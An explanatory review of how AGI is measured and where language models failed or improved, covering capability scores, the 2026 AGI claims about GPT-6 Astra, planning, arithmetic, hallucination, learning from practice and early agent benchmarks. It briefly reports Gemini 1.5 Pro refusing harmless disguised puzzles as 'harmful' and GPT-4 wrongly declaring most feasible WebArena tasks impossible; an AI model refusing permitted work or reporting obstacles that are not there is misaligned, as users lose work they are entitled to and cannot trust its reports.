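| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 earned more than half of its 27 points from general knowledge and from reading and writing. It earned four points for retrieving memories, all for fluency, such as quickly listing uses for a pencil, and none of the four available for avoiding made-up facts. Its speed points came from reading, writing and doing simple arithmetic quickly.

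GPT-4 scored zero on four of the abilities. Two of those zeros, for vision and hearing, follow from treating it as a text-only system. Eight of the ten points for working memory also require sounds, images or a combination of formats, so at least 28 of the 100 points were out of reach for any text-only model. A blind adult would lose points for the same reason, but nobody would say they lacked general intelligence.

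GPT-4's zero for reasoning is harder to accept. The category covers deduction, finding rules, understanding other people's beliefs, planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-4 reached about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, which is largely a test of reasoning from short texts. GPT-4 also got no points for calculus, despite scoring 4 out of 5 on the AP Calculus BC exam. A zero on this scale probably means that GPT-4 fell short of the standard for earning points, not that it had no ability. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tasks so that anyone can grade a model by hand, and accept that different graders may reach different totals.

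The zero for memory is more convincing, because the tasks involve remembering things like a name or a story from one day to the next, and GPT-4's parameters did not change with use. GPT-5 also scored zero for memory, so the 30-point difference between the two models came entirely from other abilities.

### What happens when the scoring rule changes

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability the same weight to reward breadth, but they say other weights could be reasonable. Leaving out vision and hearing, for example, raises GPT-4's score from 27% to 34% and GPT-5's from 57% to 59%. More extreme weights could put GPT-4 anywhere between 0%, its score on its worst abilities, and 80%, its score on general knowledge.

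The ranking is much more reliable than the totals. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights affect how far apart the two models seem, and how far each is from 100%.

A plain average has another problem, which is that it lets strength in one area make up for total failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall while being unable to store any long-term memories, and would then suffer from a form of amnesia. One way to penalize such gaps is to use a generalized mean:

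*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Each *s* is the score on one ability, from 0 to 1, and *p* controls how far a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest abilities. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which hides all the progress between them.

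A compromise is to average *M*ₚ over every value of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4 to about 7% and GPT-5 to about 24%. (The figure for GPT-5 starts from a plain average of 58%. The scores in the table give about 22%.)

These lower figures come largely from how the formula treats zeros. One zero makes *M*ₚ zero for every *p* from −1 to 0, so half of the range adds nothing to the score. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and a zero on the tenth would get about 36%, compared with 90% from the plain average. That may be fair if the missing ability is essential and nothing can replace it. But a model without long-term memory can save notes to a file or reread a long document, and may do a lot of useful work that way.

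Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long context windows are an inefficient substitute for memory and fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated knowledge. How much a zero for memory should count therefore depends partly on the length of the work, since memory matters little for an exam question but a great deal for a job. A single total can't reflect both, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the ten scores alongside it.

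### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, dropped the total altogether. This Google DeepMind group, which includes Morris, also divides intelligence into ten parts:

- perception, attention, memory and learning
- reasoning and the generation of outputs such as speech, text or actions
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
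- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others

General knowledge and mathematics, which together gave GPT-4 12 of its 27 points, are not separate abilities on this list. The group also leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware, but recommends measuring it.

Under their method, researchers test a system on a wide range of private tasks for each ability, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. They then calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each ability. A system above the median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many real situations, but one below the median on any ability would likely struggle in some.

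The human baseline is the main improvement, because earlier proposals had no robust comparison with people. It is also a lower standard than the one in *Levels of AGI*. The median adult with a high school education is worse at accounting than the median accountant, so a system could outperform that adult at accounting but not the accountant.

When the method came out in March 2026, it could not settle whether GPT-4 or any later model was a form of general intelligence. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems, and the researchers said that good tests were scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

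### The dispute of September 2026

The argument resumed on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but ended by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived.

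Both men had a commercial interest. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. Huang's announcement was his second of this kind that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

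Huxiu's *多位行业领袖宣布AGI到来，AI能力测量单位从模型转向系统* (2026) describes a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which a panel of experts could confirm that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to some confidential research. In April 2026 the companies signed a new agreement in which the payments run until 2030 whether or not OpenAI achieves AGI. Brockman could therefore announce an "AGI era" without causing a contract dispute.

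Investors hardly reacted. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists would expect real interest rates to reflect coming explosive growth. But this tests investors' expectations of AI's effect on the economy, and a system could match people at most cognitive work long before companies reorganized around it.

The evidence about Astra itself was much stronger than anything Microsoft's team had for GPT-4. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The difference shows why Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their tools, and not just the model. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a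 near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

Around the same time, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the solution, so the result does not show what Astra could do, although Astra helped verify the solution.

People who looked at this evidence still disagreed. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accepted the AGI label because Astra had written its own software tools and learned the rules of new games as it played. But Astra lost whatever it had learned when the session ended, much as GPT-4 had. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, used Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. Joscha Bach, another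 early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet.

Agüera y Arcas had not changed his mind since 2023. He told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", which would include GPT-4 and even its cruder predecessors. Four academics similarly argued in a *Nature* commentary that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* By contrast, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), published three months before Astra, set the threshold at median human performance on most cognitive tasks and described current models as "not yet general enough".

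Anyone who thinks Astra performs too poorly to be an AGI must think the same of GPT-4, which was far weaker. But someone could set the standard between the two, so that Astra qualifies and GPT-4 does not. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks against several kinds of definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only definitions concerned purely with task performance supported the claim.

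Agreeing on a test in advance can limit this sort of argument. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already listed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to the list again in his reply to Huang. Forrester objected that several of the tasks would require something closer to superintelligence.

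## Which weaknesses in reasoning and learning lasted?

The chatbots of 2023 passed hard exams, but they could not reliably plan how to stack five toy blocks, multiply two four-digit numbers or find a mistake in their own arithmetic. Most of these weaknesses shrank quickly after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering. The tendency to invent facts has been harder to reduce. Models were slowest to improve at learning from experience, with clear gains beginning only in late 2026.

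### Planning with disguised blocks

Microsoft's team had already noticed that GPT-4 planned badly, and a group around the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati measured how badly. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used Blocksworld, an old exercise from automated planning research. Colored blocks stand on a table or on one another, and the planner has to list the moves that build a particular stack, picking up only blocks that have nothing on top of them. The group set 600 problems with three to five blocks each, and a program checked every plan.

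GPT-4 solved about 35% of Blocksworld planning problems. Asking it to write down the position of the blocks after each move made almost no difference. By comparison, 39 of the 50 people who tried a Blocksworld problem found a valid plan.

The group then disguised the problems by changing the words. "Pick up" became "attack", "stack" became "overcome", and "blocks" became "objects". The logic stayed the same, so a conventional planning program does just as well on the disguised version. GPT-4 solved 4% of these problems when the prompt included a worked example, and one out of 600 when it did not.

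Kambhampati's group concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns. It had read a lot of text about stacking blocks and could produce similar text, which sometimes happened to be a correct plan. If GPT-4 had been reasoning about the rules, changing the names should hardly have mattered. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave GPT-4 the full translation from the disguised words back to the ordinary ones. It still solved only 10% of the problems, even though chatbots translate well. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained to plan in ordinary Blocksworld scored zero on the disguised version and tended to answer with moves from the original.

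The human volunteers took only the ordinary version, so nobody knows how much worse people would do if they had to "feast" on an object before they could "overcome" another. They might also struggle, though their success rate would surely not fall to one in 600.

Other chatbots had the same trouble. Without an example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the disguised problems on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

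### Multiplying long numbers

Long multiplication is a good test of whether a model can combine many easy steps. To multiply 347 by 682, a person works out nine one-digit products, carries, and adds the results to get 236,654. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² such products, so two five-digit numbers take 25.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and almost no four-digit ones. It did similarly badly on large logic puzzles. In multiplication, the first and last digits were often correct even when the whole answer was wrong. Those digits are easy to get without doing the full calculation, while the middle digits depend on nearly all of it. In 347 × 682 = 236,654, for example, the last digit depends only on 7 × 2 = 14, and rounding to 350 × 680 = 238,000 gives the first two.

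Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned to take shortcuts by matching fragments of calculations seen in training. To test this, they trained GPT-3 on a huge number of multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, as one would expect of a model that had memorized pieces of the procedure without learning the procedure itself.

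A chatbot that answers immediately also struggles with multiplication because it has to write the first digit of the answer before it has worked out the others. When the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tested o1 in September 2024, it could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. For most users this weakness disappeared even earlier, because a chatbot that can run Python doesn't need to do the multiplication itself.

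### Facts that work in only one direction

GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not name her famous son when asked who he was. Berglund and colleagues (2023) called this *The Reversal Curse*. When they asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents, it named the parent 79% of the time but the child only 33% of the time.

The web contains far more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother, which could explain the difference. So the researchers made up people, such as a composer called Uriah Hawthorne, and trained GPT-3 and other models on sentences about them. Models that learned "A is B" could complete the sentence in that order, but when given B first, they assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

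This failure probably follows from next-token prediction. Training on "A is B" adjusts what the network writes after A, but doesn't train it to write A after B. A model can easily reverse the sentence when it appears in its context, so the problem is how the network stores facts, not whether it can follow the logic.

In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta greatly reduced the reversal curse by also training on text with its words in reverse order. Longer reasoning helps less directly, by letting a model list candidates and recall each one's mother, but this works only if the list includes the right person. A model with a search engine can look up the answer, so the curse rarely matters in practice, although ordinary training still produces the same asymmetry.

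### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas such as symmetry, counting or filling in a shape.

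People find most of these puzzles fairly easy. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) found that people solved 91% of ConceptARC, a simpler set built around such ideas, while GPT-4 solved 33%. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the original ARC in 2024.

Researchers disagreed about how much of this was a failure of reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, blame perception for much of it. When an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, a change that a person would barely notice, the models' scores dropped a lot. On a similar test from psychology, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when each picture was described to them in words.

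Scores then rose very fast. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the original puzzles, or 88% with about 170 times as much computation, although OpenAI had trained it on some of the public ones. ARC Prize released a harder version in 2025. In 2026 it released the games without instructions, in which the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score on these games.

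The small amount of practice Astra needed was more surprising than its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people, even if it eventually won. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real situations often lack.

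### Checking their own answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether chatbots could catch their mistakes by rereading their work, as people often do. They had a model answer a question, asked it to find problems with its answer, then asked it to improve the answer. They found that models could not yet correct their reasoning this way.

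GPT-4 became less accurate when asked to review its own answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 76% to 38% after a single review.

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked, but some of them had used the answer key to stop the model once it was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. They argued that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, so asking them to look for problems mainly pushed them to change answers, including correct ones. Outside feedback did help in the Blocksworld study, where GPT-4 produced more correct plans when a checking program pointed out its errors.

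### What o1 changed

Before o1, chatbots could write out their reasoning when asked, but they had learned to do so mainly by imitating people's text, and people rarely publish their false starts. OpenAI trained o1's reasoning directly, using reinforcement learning. Roughly, a model tries many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

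OpenAI kept the details secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method. DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71%. During training, its reasoning grew longer and it began to re-examine its own steps, which GPT-4 had done badly.

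Longer reasoning also lets the model do more computation. The model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a problem with many steps needs many tokens. The model can also use what it has already written as input for later steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues retested Blocksworld within a week of the release of o1-preview, the early version of o1. Neither model had a worked example:

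| | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems solved | 35% | 98% |
| Disguised with misleading words | 0.2% | 53% |
| Disguised with random strings | 0% | 37% |
| Cost of 100 problems | $1.80 | $42.12 |

This was a large improvement, but o1-preview still did worse when problems were disguised or needed longer plans. It solved only 24% of ordinary problems with up to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 moves. When Valmeekam and colleagues made the goal impossible to reach, it recognized this 27% of the time and otherwise usually wrote a full plan that could not work. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

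A year later, much of the remaining gap had closed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 was competitive with a strong conventional planner on standard planning problems. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered its score, but by less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models.

The change went well beyond blocks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of AI progress. On three of them, separate lines for ordinary chatbots and reasoning models fitted best, with a sudden jump between the lines and progress two to three times as fast afterward. Those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.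 So the benefit of reasoning models may be smaller for work that is hard to grade automatically.

### Invented facts

Reasoning for longer helps much less when a model lacks the fact it needs. SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, consists of short, very specific factual questions to be answered without internet access. When OpenAI introduced it in 2024, GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions wrongly and o1-preview 48%. Later progress was uneven. In OpenAI's tests with questions about people, o3 made up answers about twice as often as o1. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions, but that Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often and came close to the human rate.

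In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues put part of the blame on how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure therefore gains by guessing. Suppose a wrong answer instead costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

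*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and it pays to answer only when more than 75% sure.

Two small OpenAI models show how much declining to answer can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got slightly fewer right (22%) but only 26% wrong, because it declined about half of the questions.

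The current hallucination rate is hard to determine. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's hallucination results after publishing its launch announcement. A spokesperson said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version and setup.

### Learning from experience

A new employee usually gets much better at the job over six months. GPT-4 and GPT-5 could not improve this way because their parameters stayed fixed, so the practical question is how much a model can learn by keeping notes.

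Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test how well models learn a game by playing it repeatedly. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness, which is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized good strategies. One playthrough of the opening section has 21 possible objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models get the rules and can take notes across playthroughs. Only the last few playthroughs count, so models can experiment early on without lowering their score.

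Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that AI models' scores stayed almost flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all finished far below an expert human, who achieved 20 objectives. Newer models started with higher scores than older ones but improved no more with practice.

The models kept making the same mistakes. Fatigue, the game's version of damage, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Experts lose about 0.6 cards per round and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which roughly halved the length of their days compared with an expert's. They also tried few of the possible decks, though the strongest may be worth twice as many objectives as the weakest. Even a strategy guide from an experienced player added only two to 3.5 objectives,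 so bad note-taking cannot have been the whole problem. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

Scores also depend on when the software compacts a long session, which means replacing older text with a summary. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, with compaction at 250,000 tokens than with compaction near the limit of its context window. The July report had already used the 250,000-token setting, so GPT-5.5 did badly there even with the better of the two. An outside audit found that the test probably underestimated what the models could learn, but also that the models let contradictions and irrelevant stories pile up in their notes.

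Then, in September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's work. Astra had found that one card let it avoid most of the game's difficulties. The best human player had used the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning.

A model can score high without learning, since a strong model might play well from the start. Epoch AI therefore compares a model's best result at the end of ten playthroughs with its best result when it gets only two. In the summer, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three.

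Stronger evidence had appeared by early December. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The human comparison is rough. It covers 13 people and measures their learning by comparing their first two games with their last two. They knew that the first games would not count, which may have exaggerated their improvement.

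Results from other long tasks are similar. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, created a benchmark of 134 realistic tasks that give agents feedback as they work. *EdgeBench*, a paper from its Seed team, reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months from one generation of models to the next.

Game results can also give a misleading impression of learning. Epoch AI found that in six months the best models went from struggling at the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. New training can produce this kind of improvement from one model to the next, so the result doesn't show whether any single model gets better with practice.

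Models in EBR-bench learn only through notes and summaries, and their parameters do not change. In 2025, Khoja and Hiscott thought continual learning would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models, perhaps one that let a model update its parameters as it worked. Models using notes have since got further than the July results suggested. But ten playthroughs take a person about one working week, and it is much less clear that notes could replace what someone learns in a year on the job.

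### Limits of the method, or gaps in training?

Some prominent researchers saw these failures as signs that language models were the wrong approach. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to accumulate mistakes, just as errors compound over a ten-step mathematics problem. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, a 1,000-token answer will be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

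Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens, and their answers get better as a result. LeCun's argument fails because these models can recover from mistakes. Huang's experiments suggest that his assumption that they can't was close to true of GPT-4, so he had identified a real weakness, but one that training could fix. He has a better case when he criticizes models' understanding of the physical world. Khoja and Hiscott describe a test of whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, on which the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

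Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training examples, and he saw the reversal curse as confirmation. The results on the disguised blocks fit his view well, since new names still lowered scores in 2025. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are much harder to reconcile with it.

Kambhampati argued that ordinary language models retrieve plausible plans and need a separate program to check them. A system of that kind reached 82% on some of the Blocksworld problems. When o1 did much better than GPT-4, his group called it "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models. On that view, o1 was a new kind of system and he was right about chatbots. But DeepSeek got similar gains by giving an ordinary language model more training. The kind of checker Kambhampati wanted graded the model during that training, but the model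 ran without it afterward.

Tools make the distinction even less clear. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own maze solvers, search algorithms and planners for each game. Kambhampati and Marcus had both recommended combining language models with conventional programs like these, but they expected people to write the programs.

Results since 2024 mostly support the view that these weaknesses were gaps in training, at least for planning, arithmetic and abstract puzzles. It is less clear how far the gains extend to problems unlike anything in the training data. In July, Epoch AI interpreted the flat board-game scores as a sign that models were still limited by what they had trained on. The scores have since risen, but AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether newer models are better at learning unfamiliar games or were trained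 on more games.

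## What happened when the chatbots were set to work as agents?

The chatbots usually failed. On four well-known tests from 2023 and 2024, the best ones completed between 2% and 15% of the tasks. People completed 72% to 92% on the three tests that had a human score. Some of the failures came from the crude software that connected the models to websites and files, and better software raised the same models' scores several times over. Even then, GPT-4 scored far below people because it made too many mistakes and rarely recovered from them.

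### How a scaffold works

A scaffold, the software that carries out a chatbot's commands, works in a loop:

1. The user sets a goal, and the scaffold puts it into a prompt with a list of permitted commands.
2. The scaffold adds an observation, such as a screenshot or the text of a web page.
3. The model writes a plan and chooses the next command.
4. The scaffold runs the command. Engineers call this step a tool call.
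5. The scaffold adds the result to the prompt and stores notes for later.
6. The loop starts again from step 2, until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the full state of the computer at step *t* as *s*ₜ. The model sees only part of that state, the observation *o*ₜ, and chooses an action *a*ₜ, which changes the state to *s*ₜ₊₁ and produces a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁. A file that isn't open is part of *s*ₜ but not *o*ₜ, so the model has to remember it or look for it.

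The most famous early scaffold was Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, explain that Auto-GPT gave the model a goal only at the start. Before each command, the model had to write its thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own work. Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, published the log of a run about investing. In the first loop, the model wrote that it needed to know the current state of the financial market, and its first command was a Google search.

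### Hopes for Auto-GPT, and how its runs failed

The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, said the software would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Gizmodo quoted a post by Richards saying that Auto-GPT could now run its own code, which let it "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". One of the project's examples was a "chef" agent that would develop and manage businesses to increase its net worth.

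Richards had at first wanted only an agent that would email him AI news every day, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*. BabyAGI, a rival scaffold by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was only 105 lines long. It had GPT-4 work through a to-do list, add new tasks and reorder them, much as Nakajima did in his own job. A friend had suggested the name half as a joke, but many people saw these programs as a step toward AGI.

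The runs soon went wrong. The developer Sully Omar built an agent to research the market for waterproof shoes, and it drifted into researching shoelaces. "They get confused," he told Fast Company, adding that the agents could not tell when they were in a loop. Part of the problem was that the standard GPT-4 could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, so the record of earlier steps soon dropped out of the prompt and the agent might repeat a subtask. The runs were also expensive. At GPT-4's launch price of 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens, a nearly full prompt cost about 25 cents, so 50 such steps cost about $12 whether or not they achieved anything.

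Yang and colleagues tested Auto-GPT more systematically. They gave it 50 shopping requests in a simulated store with over a million real Amazon products, and counted a request as a success only if Auto-GPT bought the right item with the right options at the right price. It succeeded 24% of the time with GPT-4, 14% with Claude, and 12% with GPT-3.5. A much smaller model that had been trained on the task succeeded 23% of the time. Always buying the first search result worked 6% of the time.

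The other test was a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. GPT-4 completed 49% of the chores, while Claude and GPT-3.5 each completed about 8%, partly because they struggled to work out how to heat a mug. They all used the same scaffold, so the difference must come mostly from the models.

### Why small errors ruin long tasks

An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, if its mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the task. The same formula applied to the ten-step mathematics problem, but agents often need many more than ten steps.

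| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 |

The last column comes from solving *pⁿ* = ½, which gives *n* = ln(½)/ln(*p*). For small error rates, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long. (Researchers later measured agents in a similar way, by the length of task they complete half the time.)

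This model is too simple, because agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right and repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. So learning to recover from mistakes can help as much as learning to make fewer of them.

GPT-4 was bad at finding errors by rereading its own reasoning, as Huang and colleagues had shown. An agent can notice some errors more easily because a failed command often returns an error message. But other mistakes produce no message, and some, like buying the wrong shoes, are hard to undo. One false assumption in the agent's notes can also cause many more mistakes, so mistakes are not independent. For a given error rate, mistakes that come in clusters leave more runs without any mistakes than the formula predicts, but a run that does go wrong in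 this way is harder to rescue.

### Four tests of agents

Researchers soon built tests for this kind of work. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses working copies of popular kinds of website. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that are simple for people but take some research. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses real bug reports and feature requests. *OSWorld* tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer.

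| Test | Tasks | People's success rate | Best chatbot at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 78% (computer science graduate students) | 14% (GPT-4) |
| GAIA | 466 | 92% (the people who checked the questions) | 15% (GPT-4 with plugins) |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | not measured, but programmers had resolved every issue | 2% (Claude 2) |
| OSWorld | 369 | 72% (computer science students) | 12% (GPT-4) |

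### WebArena: errands on websites

WebArena's sites include a shop, a discussion forum and a copy of GitLab, where programmers store and share code. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a short route between them on a map, and add the route to a document on GitLab. A program then checks whether the document contains the right route, so the agent can take any steps that produce it.

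GPT-4 often gave up too early. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the first version of the prompt told the model to stop if it thought a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 wrongly declared 55% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing that one line raised its score from 11.7% to 14.4%.

GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues wrote most tasks in several versions, such as copying one code project or copying all of Facebook's. GPT-4 completed every version of only four of the 61 tasks they examined.

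The students completed 78% of the WebArena tasks, and half of their failures were slips, like giving the distance when the task asked for the travel time. *WebATLAS* (2025) treats their score as evidence that many of the tasks cannot be done, which doesn't follow if people were simply careless. Other researchers did, however, find enough faults to produce WebArena-Lite, a cleaned-up set of 165 tasks that several later studies use instead.

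Published figures for the full test go out of date quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the best agents at 35% to 45%, but OpenAI had already reported 58% in January 2025 for a model it trained to use a browser.

### GAIA: questions that take some research

GAIA has three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, level 2 roughly five to ten, and level 3 any number. One of the hardest questions starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts he trained with, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space. People needed about seven minutes for a level 1 question and 18 for a level 3 question.

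| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in Auto-GPT | 14% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, read files or run calculations. The researchers picked suitable plugins for each question by hand, so GPT-4 did not have to choose them itself, as an agent normally would. Auto-GPT chose its own tools, and on level 2 it did worse than GPT-4 with no tools.

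These scores fit the compounding formula surprisingly well. GPT-4 with plugins got 30.3% on level 1, so if level 2 questions take twice as many steps, the formula predicts 0.303², or 9.2%, on level 2. The actual score was 9.7%. The close match is partly luck, since the step counts are rough. People's scores barely fell as the questions got longer, which suggests they caught many of their own mistakes.

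GPT-4 could sometimes do this too. When it needed the color of an object at the end of the film *Goldfinger*, its first search was too vague, so it searched again for the color of the parachute and found the answer.

The human score is slightly inflated because it covers only questions kept after checking. The group had repaired or dropped questions on which the checkers disagreed for reasons other than a simple mistake.

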